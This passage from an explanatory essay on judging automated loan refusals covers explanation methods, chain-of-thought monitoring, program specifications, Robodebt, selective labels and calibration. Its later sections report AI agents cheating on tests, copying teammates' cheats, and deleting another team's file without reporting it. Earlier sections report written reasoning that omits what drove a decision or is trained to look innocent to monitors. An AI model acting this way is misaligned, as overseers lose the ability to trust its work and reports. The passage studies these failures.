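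Exact Shapley values would not vary like this. But with 20 features, the formula requires 524,288 sets for each feature, so the software estimates the values from samples. The effect of sampling depends on the data. With one type of neural network, the same feature ranked first in about 96% of runs on a small German credit dataset. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. The explanations could be unstable even when the model was very confident.

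Hwang and colleagues tested a more stable version of SHAP, which replaces the comparison group with a compressed summary. It gave much the same answer each time, but that answer was often far from the one based on the full comparison group. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. The applicant could then see which reasons keep coming up.

Another approach is to trust what several methods agree on. In a case study on German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) puts the most confidence in factors such as the duration and size of the loan, because the methods agreed about them. It puts less in the applicant's age, for which one version of SHAP showed little effect at most ages. Such agreement is evidence about the model, though methods that all rely on unrealistic made-up applications could agree and still be wrong.

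### What she can infer from an explanation

Günther and colleagues prove that even a stable explanation from the bank often gives the applicant no sound basis for predicting how the model would treat a slightly different file.

They imagine that she starts with a set of models the bank might be using. Her score of 0.64 rules out every model that would have given her a different score. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows down how the remaining models could score a random sample of other applicants. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, SHAP values, LIME-style explanations, weak counterfactuals and anchors with exceptions are all uninformative. The proofs rely on the fact that someone could change a very flexible model in a tiny part of the space of possible files to produce almost any explanation for her, without changing the sampled applicants' scores. Collecting explanations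 for many applicants does not help.

The result changes if she knows that the model is simple, such as a decision tree with only a few tests. Strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions are informative even for complex models, because they determine the decision throughout a region around her data point.

This test is demanding because it requires her to be able to rule out models with certainty, and a real loan model may be much smoother than the worst cases in the proofs. Günther and colleagues leave open whether explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out. They also think that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, as LIME was with the internet posts. But if she means to rely on the explanation, the bank should also tell her how complex or stable its model is.

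### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that the bank should use a model people can read. She argues that a separate explanation can never be perfectly faithful to the original model, because if it were, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the applicant does not know whether it is wrong in her case.

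An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs through a different calculation. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions and yield the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That explanation would be false, because the original model doesn't use race. Rudin wants people to call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

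Rudin's alternative for predicting reoffending has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm found these rules, and on data from one Florida county they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If the bank used a list like this, the applicant could see which rule decided her application. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how well readable models perform.

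The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the best accuracy on large datasets, and Ribeiro and colleagues saw LIME as a way to avoid sacrificing accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) states that in credit scoring, complex models outperform simple statistical ones by enough that lenders are unwilling to give them up. Rudin answers that the gap is usually small when the data consist of meaningful features, as loan data do, and that it can close once people understand the model well enough to improve the data. She concedes that good readable models take more computing and expertise to build.

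Pratama and Tseng's own results suggest that lenders should check how much they gain from extra accuracy. They combined five models into one and tested it on 6,517 loan applications, of which 1,422 ended in default. The combined model ranked applicants better than any single model, but at the chosen threshold it caught only six more defaults than a well-tuned random forest and cut the estimated cost of errors by less than 2%. This shows that a better accuracy figure may change very few decisions. It does not show that the bank could manage with three rules, because a random forest is also too complex to read.

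Rudin's argument about fidelity is also stronger against LIME than against counterfactuals. LIME relies on a second model that might be unfaithful to the first, whereas the bank can check a counterfactual by running its own model on an income of $34,000 and observing the approval. Her objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another.

### Looking inside the model

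Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* keep the complex model and try to work out what its internal parts compute. An analyst might find a group of units in the bank's neural network that becomes active for people who are heavily in debt and new in their jobs. She could switch those units off and rerun the applicant's file. If the score rose from 0.64 to 0.71, she would have experimental evidence that the units contributed to the refusal.

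This comes closer to the cause of the output than varying the inputs does. But the analyst still has to show that she has described the group correctly, that switching it off did not disturb anything else, and that she has found most of what produced the output. Then she has to explain the result in words the applicant can understand.

### Reasoning that a language model writes out

A language model can introduce errors when it puts an explanation into words. Pratama and Tseng took the four most important factors in a credit decision, according to SHAP and LIME, and had a language model turn them into two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the risk when, according to the figures, they lowered it. This was one case and a small model, with 2.7 billion parameters, so a current model might well do better. Pratama and Tseng advise having somebody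 check the finished text against the figures. That advice applies to any model, because a false explanation may read as smoothly as a true one.

Suppose instead that the bank has a language model decide on the application. Before answering, the model writes a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning. It might write that the applicant earns little for the loan she wants, that she already uses most of her credit, and that the bank should refuse her. This text is an event record, because the model produced it while reaching its answer. The text could leave out something that influenced the decision, because the model computes a great deal that it does not write down. The applicant would still naturally read it as an explanation, because it looks like one.

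Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a version of this test with difficult science questions, in which a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning without the final answer and tries to detect the hint's influence. Other tests in the same set use stored information about the user that may sway the model's advice, or instructions that reward deliberately wrong answers.

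The bank could do the same by adding a line to an application: "A previous reviewer recommended refusal." If the line turns an approval into a refusal and the reasoning still discusses only income and debt, the reasoning has left out what changed the decision. This test is strong because the researchers already know one cause of the output, which they rarely do when they check a SHAP explanation. But a model that mentions every planted hint might still leave out influences that nobody thought to plant.

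The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much of its computation that reasoning covers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that can pass their internal results through the same layers several times. Doubling the passes from four to eight gave the models more unwritten computation, but on most tasks their written reasoning stayed about the same length.

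Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses the view that readable reasoning is a matter of luck. If developers penalise suspicious-looking reasoning, for example, a model may learn to keep the same behaviour but produce reasoning that looks more innocent. This can also happen by accident, when the reasoning leaks into the material that developers grade.

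The bank may not even have the original text of the model's reasoning, and a summary can omit reasons that the original included. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed what AI companies give their customers and found that OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could provide the full text or a summary, depending on the settings, but provided neither by default for some models.

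Even complete and accurate reasoning is useful only if somebody notices what matters in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a chain of five conditions for relying on written reasoning. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, and a weak monitor can fail to do so even if the other four conditions hold.

### Explaining right and wrong outputs equally well

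A common way to explain an image classifier's output is to highlight the parts of the picture that the classifier relied on. In Rudin's example, a picture of a Siberian husky, this method highlighted the dog as evidence for the label "husky" and essentially the same areas as evidence for the label "flute". People who publish such pictures usually show only the one for the correct label, which makes the explanation look more convincing than it is.

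A perfect explanation of the loan decision would have a similar limitation. All applicants with the same details on file get the same counterfactual and the same exact Shapley values, because both depend only on the model, the file and the comparison group. If the score of 0.64 is accurate, then of every 100 such applicants, the 64 who would have repaid get the same explanation as the 36 who would have defaulted.

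The same is true if the file contains another woman's default. SHAP could correctly identify the default as the main reason for the low score, and a counterfactual could correctly show that the bank would have lent to the applicant without it. She might recognise the mistake from this, because she knows she has never defaulted, but somebody who had defaulted would get the same explanation.

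## Wrong by the specification: when the system breaks its own rule

An explanation of the refusal leaves open whether the bank should have refused. The simplest standard to apply is the bank's own rule, and computer scientists have an exact definition of what it means for a program to follow one. Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, treat a program *f* as a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), where *o* is an output that the program can give for the input *i*. The specification *S* is another set of pairs, containing the outputs that developers and users accept for each input. The program is correct if

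for all *i* and *o*: (*i*, *o*) ∈ *f* ⇒ (*i*, *o*) ∈ *S*.

In words, whatever the program outputs for an input must be something that the specification allows for that input.

A specification can allow several outputs. A step counter's specification, for example, can accept any count close to the true one, because a slightly wrong count is still useful. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues replaced 5% of a step counter's sensor readings with zeros and still got a total close to the original 19 steps. The bank's specification is stricter, allowing only a refusal for a score of 0.64 and only a loan for 0.74.

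A single forbidden output makes a program incorrect, but it does not make its other outputs wrong. If the bank's software mishandles only scores above 0.99, the program is incorrect, but the refusal at 0.64 still follows the rule. The applicant needs to know only whether the pair of her input and her refusal belongs to *S*.

A program can also go wrong internally and still give an acceptable output. The bank's system computes a score, then compares it with 0.70. If corrupted memory changes the applicant's score from 0.64 to 0.60, Stanley-Marbell and colleagues would call this a *fault*. The system still refuses her, as the rule requires, so the comparison has *masked* the fault. If corrupted memory changes her neighbour's score from 0.74 to 0.68, the system refuses the neighbour in violation of the rule, and the fault has led to an *error*.

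Documentation is more useful for checking whether a system followed its specification than for judging the outcome by any other standard. A reviewer needs only the rule, the input and the output, and a complete log contains the last two. In a lending case, the reviewer does not have to find out whether the applicant would have repaid, whether her file was accurate, or why the model scored her as it did.

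The bank needs a record of the rule that is separate from the program. Suppose the credit committee's minutes record a rule to lend above 0.70, but the software rounds each score to one decimal place before the comparison. The neighbour's 0.74 becomes 0.7, which is not above 0.70, so the bank refuses her. A replay would produce the same refusal. A cryptographic proof that the bank ran the software it had committed to would also be valid, because the rounding is part of that software. Finding the error requires comparing the software with the minutes.

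### Slips, failures and mistakes

In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) proposed a taxonomy of errors in computing. Philosophers had written about malfunctions in tools and living things, but little about these errors. Fresco and Primiero argued that "malfunction", as philosophers of technology use the word, covers only one type. They mainly distinguish design errors, which are made by the people who created the system, from operational malfunctions, which happen when hardware fails during a run.

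Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, a dialogue between a teacher and a class of programmers, adapts their taxonomy and describes three kinds of human error:

- A *slip* is a typing or copying error by somebody who had the right idea. A programmer at the bank enters the threshold as 0.77.
- A *failure* is a poor encoding of the right idea, such as the rounding in the bank's software.
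- A *mistake* is an error in thinking through the specification itself. The committee chooses 0.70 because it believes that a default costs $700, when a default really costs $300 and the break-even point is 0.50.

Slips and failures can produce outcomes that are wrong by the specification, while a mistake produces outcomes that are right by a bad specification. In the last example, the software follows its specification when it refuses the applicant at 0.64, although the bank would have made money, on average, by lending to people like her.

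### Can software malfunction?

The bank's software did not, strictly speaking, malfunction when it refused somebody with 0.74, according to *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014). The paper distinguishes two ways of malfunctioning. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect. One model of film camera, for example, took good pictures but could overheat and burn the user.

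Their argument about software runs as follows:

1. An object dysfunctions only in comparison with normal objects of the same type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so, hardware faults aside, no copy works worse than the others.
3. A copy of a program therefore cannot dysfunction.
4. A copy cannot misfunction by itself either, because there are no normal copies without the side effect.
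5. A program as a type can misfunction, in a loose sense, if a comparable program could do the same job without the side effect.

In 2008, for example, an update to the online game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which was also the name of the operating system file that tells a computer how to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so Floridi and colleagues attribute the damage to the design and hold the designers responsible.

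They apply the same reasoning to a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes (*x* + *y*) instead of (*x* × *y*). In their view, we should judge the finished program against addition, which it performs perfectly. But if a program's actual behaviour sets the standard for its copies, only a hardware fault can make an output wrong. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues note that engineers often do take an existing program's exact behaviour as the specification when they want to build an approximation of it that uses fewer resources. That makes sense for a program they already trust, but it doesn't help the neighbour, because it would turn the rounding error into the bank's rule. Floridi and colleagues would agree that something went wrong in her case, but they would attribute it to the design.

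In *Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025), de Haas and Houkes reply that this argument rests on two false assumptions. The first is that engineers completely control what a machine does through the software they write, but software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is a self-contained unit, but many people and processes take part in creating and running it, so its performance can vary even if the hardware works and the design contains no error.

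One of Petricek's cases shows how this might happen. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all its servers except one. The new version reused a setting that had switched on outdated code in the old version. When the firm turned the setting on, the server with the old version ran that code and issued millions of erroneous trades. The firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. No hardware had failed, and each server followed the instructions installed on it.

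Floridi and colleagues could answer that reusing the setting was a design error, or that the two versions were different programs. The first answer is partly right, since a new setting would have been safer. But the reused setting would have done no harm if staff had updated every server, so the design was not the only cause.

This dispute matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding whether an outcome was wrong. The neighbour has the same complaint about the refusal at 0.74 whether it came from a typing error, a bad memory chip or an old version of the software on one server.

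### Why learned models strain the definition

In all these cases, somebody could have written down the right output in advance. The bank has a rule for turning scores into decisions but none for turning applications into scores. Nobody at the bank stated that an income of $30,000 and credit use of 80% should give a score of 0.64.

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out that developers turn to machine learning because they lack a specification. They compare a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is either correct or incorrect, and a program that got 98% of returns right would be defective. Developers have examples of good captions but no rule that separates good from bad, and human judges may disagree.

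In conventional software, an output that violates the specification is a bug. A model's wrong prediction may not be one, because developers expect some errors even when each answer is clearly right or wrong. For some hard problems they would be happy with 30% correct answers, while for others 99% is acceptable but unimpressive.

Without a specification, it is also hard to say which part of a system went wrong. Kästner and colleagues discuss a captioning system in which one part detects objects, a second writes 500 candidate sentences, and a third picks the best sentence for the picture. For one photograph the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the second part had written an odd sentence about it, and the third had picked that sentence, so the error could be attributed to any of the three.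 For another photograph, researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse. It had described a teddy bear on a computer, and now it also included a person the detector had never reported. In a tax program, by contrast, fixing one component should never make the whole less correct.

Kästner and colleagues warn against exaggerating the contrast between conventional software and learned models. Most conventional software has only informal or partial specifications, though engineers could in principle supply the missing parts on request. Developers can also state some exact requirements for a learned model. For example, the bank could require that extra income never lower a score. If two applications differed only in income and the higher earner scored lower, the model would have broken that rule, even though nobody knows what either score should have been.

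A learned system can also contain ordinary bugs, which its expected errors may hide. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps two columns of the training data, so that the model learns from borrowers' postcodes instead of their incomes. The bug lowers the model's accuracy on past loans from 94% to 92%, which still meets the bank's requirement of 90%. The bank cannot tell from a single wrong prediction whether the bug caused it. To find out, it would have to correct the data, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changed.

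### Four specifications for one mistranslation

In January 2016 Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also turned the name of Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, into "sad little horse". The system had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Petricek's pupils disagree about whether this was an error because they have different specifications in mind.

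| What counts as the specification | Verdict on "Mordor" |
|---|---|
| The training procedure: run this learning algorithm on these texts | Correct, if the algorithm ran as written |
| An accuracy target: for example, good translations of 95% of test sentences | None, because the target concerns the total |
| The test suite | Wrong only if one of the tests covers it |
| The designers' intention: translate accurately | Wrong |

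Training and translating are separate computations. Training takes a collection of texts and produces a model, while translating takes a sentence and produces another sentence. One pupil defends the translation by saying that the system simply followed its learning algorithm, but this shows only that the training ran correctly. If that were enough to make the translation correct, no output of a properly trained model could be wrong, not even gibberish. The bank would be making the same error if it defended the 0.64 by saying that the model had learned from real loans.

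Another pupil suggests looking at how Google fixed the problem. On this view, if Google only had to remove some texts from the training data, the program itself contained no error, but if Google had to change the algorithm, its designers had made a mistake. A classmate finds it strange that a later repair should decide the question. The repair may well show where the cause lay, but it cannot change whether "Mordor" was an acceptable translation when it appeared.

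An accuracy target is not a specification in the formal sense, because it does not define which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. If a model gets *k* of *n* test sentences right, the target requires only that *k*/*n* ≥ 0.95, regardless of which sentences the model gets wrong.

A test suite fits the formal definition of a specification, but it is a weak one because it fixes the output only for the inputs it lists and allows any output for the rest. If none of Google's tests covered the word, "Mordor" was an acceptable translation, and it would become wrong once somebody added a test for it. Programmers who write their tests first see such additions as a way of discovering the specification. Petricek points out the odd consequence that if the tests are the specification, there are no failures, only slips and mistakes. Code that passes every test has met the specification, so any remaining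 problem must come from the choice of tests.

Judging an output by the designers' intention leads to the verdict most users would give, but that intention is the vaguest of the four. One pupil dismisses "do an accurate translation" as a marketing slogan, and the phrase does not settle how to translate an insult or a pun. Designers may also not know what they meant until they see an output they dislike.

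For decisions about people, the best specification to use is whatever the organisation stated beforehand in enough detail to settle the case, because an organisation that may choose its specification afterwards can always find one that its system met. By this test, the bank has a specification for the refusal but none for the score. It can say that refusing somebody with a score of 0.64 was correct by its rule. Neither the bank nor the applicant can use a specification to judge the score itself, so she would have to challenge it by another standard.

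### Robodebt: software that worked as designed

The problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme was its specification, which was exact. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. If the two did not match and the recipient had not supplied payslips or similar evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

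Take a man who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, which is 13 fortnights, and then loses his job. His income for the year is $26,000. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that he earned nothing. The system computes

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000

and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which he had no earnings.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rates were more complicated.) The man was entitled to the full $500, so he correctly received 13 × $500 = $6,500. He would have been entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50 a fortnight, or $650 in total, on the averaged income of $1,000. The system therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, when he owes nothing. Averaging does no harm to somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because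 their work is irregular.

Australian law based a person's entitlement each fortnight on their income in that fortnight, which an annual average does not show. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. The government later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that such averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

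The $5,850 was correct under the specification that officials gave the programmers. Better testing would not have prevented it, because $5,850 would have been the expected result in any test based on that specification. Perfect logs would have shown that the system had followed its instructions for every debt.

It is clearer to call the Robodebt debts right by the specification and wrong by the norm, which includes the law, than to treat the law as the specification. One could object that the law was the real specification, since the scheme existed to recover money that people legally owed. Robodebt would then resemble the program that adds when it should multiply, because its design did not compute the intended function. But the programmer wrote the plus sign by accident, whereas officials chose averaging. Calling the debts wrong by the norm also directs attention to the officials who adopted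 the rule, since the programmers had no bug to fix.

### AI agents that pass the test by cheating

Robodebt's designers got the calculation they had asked for. Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by writing and running code, may get a result that passes their written test but defeats its purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) calls this *reward hacking* and defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

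Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts lists of numbers, and accepts the work if it passes three tests. The agent could write a function that returns the expected answers for the three test lists but leaves every other list unsorted. If the tests are the specification, this function is correct for every input, because the tests allow any output for lists they do not include, even though it is not the sorting function the programmer asked for.

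The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents behave like this. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three things that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

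| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates depend on a fuller standard than the instruction in the task. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion did free up space, but it counts as cheating because it crossed a boundary that any employee would understand, whether or not the instruction mentioned it. It was wrong by the specification if the instruction forbade touching other teams' files, and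 otherwise wrong only by the intention behind the task.

Developers might have only themselves to blame when they treat a test as the whole specification. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives this view some support. In its experiment, agents from six leading models were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% of the agents cheated, and those agents had met the stated condition for acceptance.

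But Vaid's other results are hard to explain as honest misunderstandings of the task. When agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled "rejected", most copied it anyway, even though the label was evidence that passing the visible tests was not enough. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", so the label made some difference, but a clearer statement of what counts as acceptable would probably not have stopped most of the cheating.

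Cheating is hard to detect for the same reason it is hard to prevent. Efroni notes that researchers usually rely on people or language models to inspect an agent's work, and that both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni also tests whether instructions can prevent cheating, including cheats that the instructions do not anticipate. Forbidding each known cheat makes the specification longer, but an agent can still obey all of it and find a loophole that nobody thought to list.

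## Wrong by the facts: when the prediction does not come true

The applicant has no specification with which to challenge her score of 0.64, but she may have a simpler complaint, that she would have repaid the loan. If that is true, the refusal was wrong by the facts. To check an output in this way, people need a *ground truth*, the value they take as the correct answer, which here is whether she would have repaid.

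Some ground truths are easier to establish than the loan applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues also discuss schools that use software to detect cheating. When a school accuses a student, she has already either cheated or not, and an early draft of her essay might show which. When a bank decides on a loan, the applicant's repayment is still in the future. If the bank refuses, she never gets a loan to repay, so her complaint is about whether she would have repaid it.

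### Refusals that leave no trace

The bank's decision can turn out in four ways, and it learns the result in only two of them.

| | She would repay | She would default |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lends | Right, and the bank sees it | Wrong, and the bank sees it |
| The bank refuses | Wrong, and nobody sees it | Right, and nobody sees it |

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant comes back to court only if the defendant is released, so the cases with known outcomes are those of defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample.

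D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions. D'Amour could check whether a borrower had defaulted if the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but had no outcome to check if the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because that loan was never made.

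Suppose officers lent to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of the 600 (8%) defaulted. An AI would have lent to 650 of the applicants. The officers had lent to 550 of these, of whom 40 defaulted, and had turned away the other 100. The AI's default rate would have been 6% if all of those 100 had repaid and 22% if none had. The AI may be slightly better than the officers or far worse, and we cannot narrow the range from the records without further assumptions.

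Lenders often make an assumption about how refused applicants would have behaved. In one form of "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes, a model estimates this behaviour and analysts treat the estimates as real outcomes. This is reasonable if refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same data. But a loan officer may have turned somebody down because of something that came up in an interview and never went into the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information makes the problem worse. Even without it, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) found in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail. They might fail at our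 bank because, if it never lends below 0.70, it has no borrowers like the applicant to learn from.

Another method, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction*, avoids guessing by using the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Say a lenient officer accepts 90 of every 100 loan applicants and a strict one accepts 80. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, removes the ten whom the model scored lowest, and compares the defaults among the remaining 80 with those among the strict officer's 80. Every outcome in the comparison is known because everyone in it received a loan. The method works only if the two officers saw similar applicants, and it cannot show whether the ten people whom even the lenient officer refused would have defaulted.

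A randomised trial can also compare how many mistakes two groups made when nobody observed the mistakes themselves. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials in which some officers get advice from an AI and others do not. Suppose each group of officers handles 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The officers without advice make 540 loans that borrowers repay, and the officers with advice make 580. Because the applicants were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay, even if nobody knows that number. The advised officers therefore wrongly refused about 40 fewer applicants, although nobody can identify which 40.

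The bank could also lend to some of the people it would normally refuse. On the toy lender's terms, lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants with a score of 0.64 would cost it about $6,000, and it would learn whether roughly 64 of them repay. D'Amour notes that a bad loan costs the lender money, but as long as the bank doesn't find out who would repay, its mistaken refusals mostly harm the applicants.

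### Predictions that change the outcome

A refusal removes the outcome altogether, while a milder decision can make it more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

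Their paper works out a version of this with a biased coin, which translates easily into loans. Suppose a second bank lends to everyone but charges more when the score is below 0.50. One group of borrowers would repay with probability 0.30 at the normal rate. With a score of *s*, the extra interest reduces this to

0.30 − 0.2 × (0.50 − *s*).

The bank first gives them a score of 0.30, the rate at which they would repay without the extra interest. The extra interest lowers their repayment rate to 0.26. The bank notices that its scores are too high, retrains the model and gives them 0.26, and repayment falls to 0.252. With further retraining, the score and the repayment rate both settle at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who compared scores with repayments would find nothing wrong. Yet five in every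 hundred of these borrowers default because the bank used its predictions to set their interest.

A bank can even improve its measured accuracy by making outcomes worse. A common measure is the *squared error*, which is the square of the difference between the score and the outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. At the stable score of 0.25, the average squared error for this group is about 0.188. If the bank lowers the score to 0.17, repayment drops to 0.23 and the error falls to about 0.183. The score is now too low, but the outcome is easier to predict because more borrowers default.

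Social scientists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they help to bring about, but warns that such predictions may be useless. Suppose pupils pass if their teacher predicts a pass, fail if she predicts a failure, and pass half the time if she gives them a 50% chance. A teacher who gives everyone 50% will be right about the pass rate every year, but she won't know which pupils will pass, and all of them would have passed if she had predicted it.

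Predictions can also be self-defeating. A forecast that a disease will spread may lead to drastic public health measures that stop it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) observes that the forecast may look mistaken in hindsight largely because people acted on it. Something similar could happen to the bank's counterfactual explanation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts advice on how to get a better decision as a form of performative prediction. If the bank tells people that an income of $34,000 would get them a loan, some will reach it with a few months of overtime, and a recorded income of $34,000 will become a less reliable sign of repayment.

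### One event cannot refute a probability

Suppose none of these obstacles applies, and we learn that the applicant would have repaid. The refusal was then wrong by the facts, but the score of 0.64 was not necessarily wrong, since it allows for both results.

What can be right or wrong about a score shows up only over many cases. A model is *calibrated* if, among all the people to whom it gives the score *v*, a share *v* turn out to repay:

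P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*) = *v*) = *v*.

Here *f*(*X*) is the score and *Y* = 1 means repayment. If the bank refuses 1,000 applicants whom a calibrated model scores at 0.64, about 640 of the refusals are wrong by the facts, because those applicants would have repaid. This happens even though the model's estimate of the group's risk was accurate.

If the bank had lent to all 1,000 applicants, it would still have made factual mistakes, but 360 instead of 640. It prefers to refuse them all because a default costs it more than a good loan earns.

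Many outcomes together can discredit a score. If the 1,000 people behave independently of each other, chance alone will usually keep the number who repay between about 610 and 670. If only 500 repaid, the score of 0.64 would be untenable. (A recession could also produce such a figure by hitting everybody at once, in which case the behaviour is not independent.)

Calibration is a weak test by itself. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains exactly every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who announces 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Likewise, if 76% of all loan applicants repay, a model that gives every applicant 0.76 is perfectly calibrated, and it would get our applicant her loan.

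Dawid therefore also asks that the forecasts match the outcomes within any subset that one can pick out from the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. The lazy weather forecaster fails this test on the odd-numbered days, and the lazy lender fails it among people who use most of their available credit.

### Whether she has a true probability

This leaves two calibrated models, one giving the applicant a 0.64 probability of repaying and the other 0.76. It is not clear that she has a real probability of repaying, so there may be no fact about which model is nearer to it.

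If a probability is a frequency in a group, it depends on which group is chosen. Suppose a self-employed woman who has lived at one address for ten years applies for a loan. Among the bank's past borrowers, 62% of the self-employed repaid their loans, as did 81% of those who had lived at one address for ten years, but the bank has never lent to anyone in both groups. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the *reference class problem*. Narrowing the group to people exactly like her does not help, because she is the only one. A computer model does not remove the problem either. Roth and Tolbert (2025) remark in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that training a model ultimately amounts to finding groups automatically.

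Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise both for the theory that probabilities are frequencies and for its main rivals, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief.

Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to some body of information. Suppose the bank obtains the rent records of the 1,000 applicants who scored 0.64. A calibrated model might now give 500 of them 0.80 and the other 500 0.48. The average is still 0.64, so the old and new scores are each correct for the information the bank had at the time. With enough information about everyone, perhaps the scores would all become 1 or 0. Dawid doubts that they would settle on some natural value before that. He writes that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, so nobody should judge a forecast by how close it comes to one.

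This does not make scores arbitrary. Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass his strict test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. But changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not make a forecaster fail, so the test does not determine the score for a particular person.

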